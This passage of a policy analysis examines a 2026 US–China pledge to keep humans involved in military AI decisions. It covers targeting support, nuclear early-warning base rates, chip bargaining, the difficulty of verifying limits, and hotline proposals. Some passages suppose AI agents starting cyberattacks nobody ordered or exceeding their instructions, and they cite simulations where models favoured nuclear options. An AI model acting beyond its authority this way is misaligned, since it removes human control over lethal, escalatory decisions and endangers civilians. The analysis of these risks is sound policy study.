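| AI agents begin an attack on a power grid that nobody ordered | Forbidden | Forbidden if a cyberattack counts as major | Forbidden if a cyberattack counts as major |
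| A model ranks 500 targets and an officer approves the list within minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Washington is least likely to have meant the broadest version. American ships already carry defences that can fire automatically under an operator's supervision. If "any" meant a human decision for every shot, the United States would have to switch those defences to a slower mode when they were most useful. It could avoid this by counting the sailor who turned the system on as "involved", but then almost any autonomous weapon would qualify.

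The narrowest version of the pledge would not restrict the Pentagon's known plans. Hegseth had announced the Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier, to build robotic weapons in large numbers. Under that version, a general who orders thousands of drones into battle has launched the operation, and the drones could carry out the rest of it without further human control.

In the last row of the table, the officer's approval satisfies all three versions, although he may have spent less than a second on each target. Of the four cases, ranking targets is by far the closest to what the Pentagon is known to want from commercial frontier models. So even the widest reading of the understanding would hardly affect decision support, the kind of military AI that has grown fastest in American forces.

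### Control over a decision that a model has shaped

The same problem is more dangerous in NC3, the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders. One model could classify a satellite's signal, another could combine it with radar tracks and intercepted messages, and a third could write the president a summary with a list of possible responses.

The president still decides, which satisfies both the Lima and Shenzhen pledges. But a mistake at any of these stages reaches the president as a fact or an option, with no sign that it came from uncertain AI output.

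The example is hypothetical, and how far either country has gone is not publicly known. US Strategic Command acknowledges using AI to interpret data. For China, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He was speaking of military decisions in general, not nuclear ones. But if one side acts faster, the other has less time to check its own warnings, so each country's use of AI can weaken human control in the other.

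An accurate warning system can still raise mostly false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 10 million tense days, 100 bring a real attack. The system detects 99 of those attacks but also raises a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand, or about 10,000 times. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms are real, so a president who hears one should put the chance of an attack at about 1%, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days.

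A second system that is just as accurate and works independently would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. Of the 108 alarms that both systems report, 98 would be real, so the president should be about 91% confident in such an alarm. The second system makes the warning worth acting on because it would rarely make the same mistake as the first.

But if the second opinion comes from an analyst who relies on the same model as the first system, or from a summary that the model wrote, it will repeat the original mistake almost every time. The chance of an attack is still about 1%, but the president may believe it is 91% because the two warnings seem independent.

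| What reaches the president | True chance of attack | What the president may believe |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | About 1% | About 1% |
| Two independent alarms | About 91% | About 91% |
| Two alarms that share one model's mistake | About 1% | About 91% |

A human is fully in charge in all three cases, but their ability to stop a mistake depends on having some evidence that did not pass through the model. Neither pledge addresses this need. The nuclear clause dropped from the Political Declaration came closer because it also covered the steps that inform a decision.

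AI could make early warning more reliable. A good model might detect that a supposed missile is moving like a satellite, or that a second report copies the first. If it cut the false alarms in the example from 10,000 to 1,000, the chance that any one alarm meant a real attack would rise from 1% to 9%, and there would be far fewer alarms to misjudge. Banning AI from early warning would give up that benefit. The danger comes from letting one system both issue a warning and confirm it.

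Models can also influence which response a leader chooses. War on the Rocks cites research in which some large language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. In such experiments, researchers typically describe a confrontation to a model, cast it as a leader or adviser, and record which actions it picks. The results suggest that the advice a headquarters gets may depend on which model it buys. They are a poor guide to how often a real adviser would suggest a nuclear strike, since a model's choices can change with the wording of the scenario and the actions on offer, and it has nothing at stake. They also don't show how a president would respond to such advice. But even a recommendation the president rejected could make a smaller strike look moderate by comparison.

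One AI error has reportedly brought the United States and China close to a crisis. According to War on the Rocks, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between them in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. "Nearly" could mean anything from forces on alert to an official's exaggeration. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show whether human control worked. An analyst may have checked the report against other sources and rejected it, as the pledges intend, or someone may have noticed the mistake by luck, in which case the next one might get through. Either way, a rule requiring human involvement would have changed little, because a report like this does harm by misleading the people who read it.

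Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects AI mistakes to keep causing deaths "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also concedes that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war, and he wants governments to work these out first. Without such scenarios, negotiators can agree that a human must be involved but have little basis for deciding at which step, or with what information.

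### Three explanations for the same pledge

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Pentagon had been running GenAI.mil for eleven months and had shut out a supplier that insisted on limits. If Bessent's account is right, the two governments still reached some agreement on military AI. That makes it hard to maintain the strongest version of the claim that adoption undercuts diplomacy, which is that adoption on this scale makes such agreement impossible.

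The looser wording on human control probably has more to do with how Trump conducts summits than with how many officers use a chatbot. Critics of the Pentagon also expected pledges to remain but lose their content, and the change from "control" to "involved", and from a published sentence to a television interview, looks like an example. But the rest of the trip was just as vague. KJZZ describes its results as mostly agreements to keep talking, and even a trade deal with Thailand recorded only a "substantial conclusion" of negotiations.

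China accepted a wider pledge after the United States had deployed more AI, as the bargaining-chip argument predicts, but that sequence alone is weak evidence for the argument because China's position hardly seems to have changed. A Chinese delegate had called for human control of weapons at A Coruña in February, and Xi had called for human control of AI in September. Trump was still resisting curbs at the September summit, and KJZZ describes the joint guardrails as "a new move from Trump". If either side changed position that autumn, it was the United States, which had the lead in AI.

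Perhaps Xi wanted the pledge because American deployment worried him. Military AI would then meet one requirement for a bargaining chip, which is that China wants it limited. But Washington would have given China what it wanted in return for only the same promise from Beijing, as far as the record shows. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent did not attribute the understanding to leverage. In May he had credited the American lead with bringing China to talks on AI, but in November he told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

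He described the race and the pledge as "two very different" matters. The United States had to stay ahead, and both countries wanted a human involved before a major operation. This is the compatibility argument in its simplest form, and it fits the events of that autumn better than the other two views do. That is partly because none of Bessent's three versions of the pledge would require the Pentagon to change any use of frontier models it has disclosed. The understanding is therefore little evidence of whether fast adoption could coexist with a limit that did require change.

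The understanding also supports the idea that Washington's refusals had more to do with which other countries were involved than with military AI. VOA reported that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That same week he promised guardrails by "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi.

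## Whether military AI can be traded at all

Trump and Xi outlined one reciprocal deal in 2026. Each side would cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, a swap Trump called "30-for-30", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both governments could check customs records afterwards, but they had not finalised the deal by mid-November. A bargain over military AI would also need a concession from each side and a way for the other to verify it.

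### What the two governments discussed

The US and Chinese governments agreed in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. They had announced few details by July, when Chow (2026) reported on the plan in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

The United States and China gave their AI talks a name in Washington in September. The White House called them the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, according to the Korea Times, and said the two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council announced both the dialogue and the channel in almost the same sentences, with "AI" in place of "SI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid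 AI tensions*, reports that the governments have not explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other.

Bessent added a third item on 10 November, in a speech about the coming Shenzhen meeting. He expected the two sides to compare how they test powerful models before companies release them and how they keep human judgement in charge (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). Testing before release mainly concerns the laboratories that build models, and it would not restrict what the Pentagon does with a model afterwards.

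No evidence has emerged that Washington offered to limit its forces' use of frontier models at any of the three meetings, or that Beijing asked it to. The closest thing is the Shenzhen pledge on human involvement, but it applies equally to both countries and nobody has linked it to a concession. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). He did raise arms control at the summit, but the line about it in Tulsa Today's list of the summit's results, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says only that he advocated negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, and does not mention AI.

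If American deployment worried Beijing enough that it would offer concessions in exchange for a limit, Chinese officials could have said so at any of three meetings in seven months. They also had a reason to say so publicly, since it would have made Washington look like the obstacle. Summit summaries are short and might omit a request that one leader made privately and the other refused, but the possibility of a secret request is not enough to support the bargaining-chip argument.

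### Chips for restraint

Export controls on advanced chips are much better bargaining material than the models on GenAI.mil because they come closer to meeting the four conditions for a bargaining chip. China badly wants the controls eased, Washington can tighten or relax them by changing a rule, and a Chinese buyer knows at once whether it can get the chips. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their country's AI. When the Biden administration sent technical experts to talks on AI risk to describe the dangers the two countries shared, China sent diplomats, who complained about the chip controls.

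The United States and China have already bargained over export controls. In September 2025, as CNA recounts, Washington extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic and military products need. Both then suspended their measures under a truce, which they have since extended to 10 January 2027. This was a bargain in the strict sense, because each side held back something the other feared. But Washington got access to minerals in return, and military AI was not part of the deal.

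The timing suggests that Washington did not trade access to chips for the Shenzhen pledge. A new US rule against Chinese firms' use of American chips in third countries took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's own department was therefore tightening the controls while he prepared the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

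Some evidence points the other way. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the trip, according to American media reports cited by CNA. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there", which sounds more like courtesy than part of a trade. He also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. However, Bessent told CNBC to expect no change in policy.

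Nvidia's H200 is currently the most advanced chip China may buy. According to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026), Bessent said "we" had already agreed on that threshold, but he did not make clear whether he meant the two governments or the Trump administration. The H200 is losing value as an inducement. China has ordered few of them, which Bessent attributed to its efforts to build its own chips, and Nvidia said that week that it had stopped shipping the H200's whole product family to China. Washington would probably have to offer something better to get a serious concession.

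Trading chips for military restraint also has a flaw that the tariff swap does not. Advanced chips would help China build the military AI that the agreement was supposed to limit. If China then broke its promise, Washington could refuse further sales but could not get the delivered chips back. An American negotiator would therefore want good evidence of compliance before handing over the chips, and that evidence is very hard to obtain for AI.

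### Bessent's claim about competition

When CNBC asked how the United States could join China in limiting military AI and still win the race, Bessent said the human-involvement pledge had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) gives his fuller reply, in which he called Chinese models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based attacks and described American laboratories as the best defence.

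If Bessent is right, the pledge was not a bargain over military AI, because such a bargain would change either which country is ahead or what that country can do with its lead. His claim fits the loose pledge he described, since neither government has shown any wish to start a major operation without a human, and so neither lost an advantage by ruling it out. A more demanding pledge would affect competition at once. For example, if an officer had to spend ten minutes on every target, the side whose software proposes targets faster would lose more. Bessent also had a political reason to deny any trade, since critics could have called it a concession to China, so his denial is weaker evidence than the fact that neither side visibly gave anything in return.

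China had several reasons to talk that did not depend on the Pentagon's use of AI. It wanted to keep the tariff truce. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, which gave it reason to keep meeting him whatever was on the agenda. Chow reports that worry about AI grew in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, in April. This partly supports Bessent's view in May that the American lead had brought China into talks. But the alarm came from a company's lead in models, which Beijing could see whether or not the Pentagon used them.

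The best evidence for the bargaining view comes from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. In September, he argued in a government outlet that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran (The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). So American military use impresses at least one senior Chinese official. But it may not make him want a limit, because believing that AI is transforming war gives him just as much reason to want more of it.

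Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that either government wants to slow down. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a set of short expert comments on the September summit, he writes that China suspects American talk of safety is a way to "lock it in second place", and that Beijing is optimistic about managing the near-term risks on its own. If he is right, a larger American lead makes China more suspicious of limits, the opposite of what the bargaining argument implies.

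### What an inspector would have to see

If Washington offered to stop its forces from using frontier models to rank targets in exchange for China doing the same, each side would need a way to check that the other had complied.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to limit than others. When outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, a rival needs more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. The more widely the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy, the more inspectors will learn about matters unrelated to the agreement. Governments find agreement hardest when a technology has both problems.

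Limits on a commercial model in a classified network are hard to verify, because its military uses are difficult to tell apart from its other uses and an inspection could expose unrelated secrets. A missile silo is easy to verify because it looks like nothing else and a satellite can photograph it without revealing other military secrets. The same copy of a commercial model can summarise a travel policy and rank targets. Only the request and the data change, and neither is visible from outside the building. Civilian customers use much the same model, so finding it on a military server does not show how it is used. The Pentagon also wants these models across its secret and top secret networks, where an inspector looking for evidence of targeting would come across intelligence sources, war plans and weaknesses in American equipment.

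In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this second problem explains most of the failure to limit weapons throughout history. In their account, monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security, and often no level of monitoring does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections that could find banned weapons could also help the United States attack the regime.

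This could defeat a deal that both sides want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban on ranking targets is worth 40 units to Washington and holds only if each side would catch at least half of any violations.

| What Chinese inspectors may see | Share of violations they would catch | Harm to the United States from what they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, photographed by satellite | 5% | 0 |
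| Contracts and lists of the models in use | 20% | 10 |
| Staff's requests to the models, and the data behind them | 90% | 80 |

Only the last kind of access catches enough violations, and Washington loses twice as much from that access as it gains from the deal. With missile silos, satellite photographs alone might catch 95% of violations without any such loss, so the two sides could sign.

Ordinary talks raise a mild form of the same problem. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue on AI gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That is a sensible reason for Americans to keep talking, but it also gives any Chinese official who reads Chow's report an equally good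 reason to say little.

Technical tools might eventually ease the conflict. Scientists have worked on instruments that let nuclear inspectors confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. Engineers might similarly build a sealed log that proves an officer approved each strike but doesn't reveal the target. But the log would show only that someone pressed a button, not how much thought they gave it, and it would cover only the systems connected to it. An army could run another copy of the model on a server that inspectors don't know about, which is much easier than hiding a second missile force.

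Governments can also sign a limit without any means of checking compliance. They did so with the 1972 convention against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. A state that expects such cheating will concede very little in return for an unverified promise.

This is a problem for the bargaining argument. As the United States spreads frontier models through its forces, a rival has more reason to fear them, but a limit on them also becomes harder to check and inspections would reveal more. In the earlier calculation, p and q both rise. A limit would have been easiest to verify when few units had the models, but China then had the least reason to make concessions for one.

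### Lonergan's case for smaller steps

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist, thinks governments should aim for something less ambitious. In a November 2026 War on the Rocks article, she points out that the SI Dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and that both measures lack any means of verification or enforcement. She therefore proposes to judge them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

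She doubts that arms control is achievable. New START has expired, there are now three major nuclear powers instead of two, and none of them seems keen on new treaties. General-purpose AI makes cheating hard to detect and makes states reluctant to disclose what they have. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same two obstacles. Nobody knows how large the military advantages of AI will be, so a government that accepts a limit now cannot tell what it is giving up.

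Confidence-building measures require less and have worked between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two countries signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and created centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

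*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made a similar case before the Beijing summit. It favoured measures to prevent accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. It also noted that the Lima pledge had taken "a year of grinding diplomacy", even though the pledge required neither government to change anything.

Washington would give up some secrecy under Lonergan's approach. To report that an AI system has malfunctioned, it must admit to having the system and reveal something about how it fails. Either side could breach the arrangement by, for example, leaving a call unanswered or not reporting an incident. The other side would notice an unanswered call, but it would learn of an unreported incident only if it found out independently. CNAS (2021) lists transparency, notification and monitoring as the usual tools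 of confidence-building, and so far the incident channel provides only for notification.

Lonergan concedes that states can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. She also suggests that a departure from expected behaviour can give early warning of trouble. The Russian example does little to support this, since the announcement came after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun.

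China's record with hotlines is a more immediate problem. Beijing suspended a military line to Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Bresnick expects the AI notification system to be little use for much the same reason.

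The two armed forces are at least discussing crisis communication. A new group on the subject met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the Pentagon promised further discussions but gave no details of what the officers had agreed. The group is separate from the channel that Bessent arranged, and a Chinese official with an urgent message about a military AI system might not know which to use. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, Beijing sees infighting in Washington and does not "really know who they can talk to".

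None of these measures depends on American leverage. Both countries benefit from avoiding an accidental war, so neither has to offer the other concessions to get it to talk. If such measures are the most that the two governments can achieve, Washington's fast adoption of AI has given them more possible accidents to discuss but has not brought about the talks.

### The proposals from Brookings and Fudan

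Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, want more than a phone line. They belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They published their ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), shortly before the September summit. According to The Straits Times, neither government had publicly endorsed the ideas.

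Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

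| Proposal | What Washington would give up | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI never decides alone to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, since this is already its policy | Hardly at all, even after a launch |
| Only humans start cyberattacks on NC3 or vital infrastructure | Speed, and any plan to let AI agents pick such targets | The victim would see the attack but not who or what ordered it |
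| Protections for energy, finance and healthcare | Some targets it might want in a war | Through the damage, if the victim could trace it |
| A shared definition of human control | The freedom to interpret the phrase as it likes | In published rules, but rarely in practice |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Some secrecy about failures | An unanswered call, or an incident that comes out later |

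Sisson's rule on cyberattacks avoids part of the inspection problem, because China could detect an attack on its nuclear communications without looking inside an American network. But China could not see whether an American officer had ordered the attack or an AI agent had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control, which is the distinction the rule addresses.

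A ban on all cyberattacks against the other side's NC3 would be easier to check than a rule keeping a person in charge of the decision to attack. Any attack that China could trace to the United States would be a breach, whether a person or an AI had started it, and Washington could not use a malfunction as an excuse. But the United States would give up the option of disrupting Chinese nuclear communications in a war, which is a far bigger concession than keeping a person in charge. Agreements on infrastructure involve the same tradeoff, because a plainer ban on visible acts also restricts the military more.

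Jiang's hotline is for the minutes after such an attack. He describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. The first country could call to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. To be believed, it would have to do something that a guilty government would not, such as shutting the system down at once or handing over its records. The records would be better proof, but they would also show the other side how the system works, so Washington would again have to choose between being believed and keeping its secrets.

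Sisson has admitted that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI crisis is, or to decide which kinds to govern first. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University quotes her and treats this problem as part of a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao argues that Washington and Beijing must move beyond that dilemma before they can build confidence on AI. The Cold War hotline is a good counterexample, because the two superpowers set it up at the height of their rivalry and kept building missiles afterwards.

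Most of these proposals would not affect GenAI.mil or the classified networks. Under any of the red lines, an officer could still use a frontier model to sort intelligence or rank targets, as long as a human ordered the strike. The exception is the shared definition, which Jiang wants so that the two countries cannot use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. If they agreed that meaningful control requires enough time to examine each target and some evidence that did not come from the model, the Pentagon would have to change how it uses decision support. Washington would then at last be offering China a limit on frontier models. But outsiders could not tell a breach from compliance, because an officer's name would appear on the approved list in both cases.
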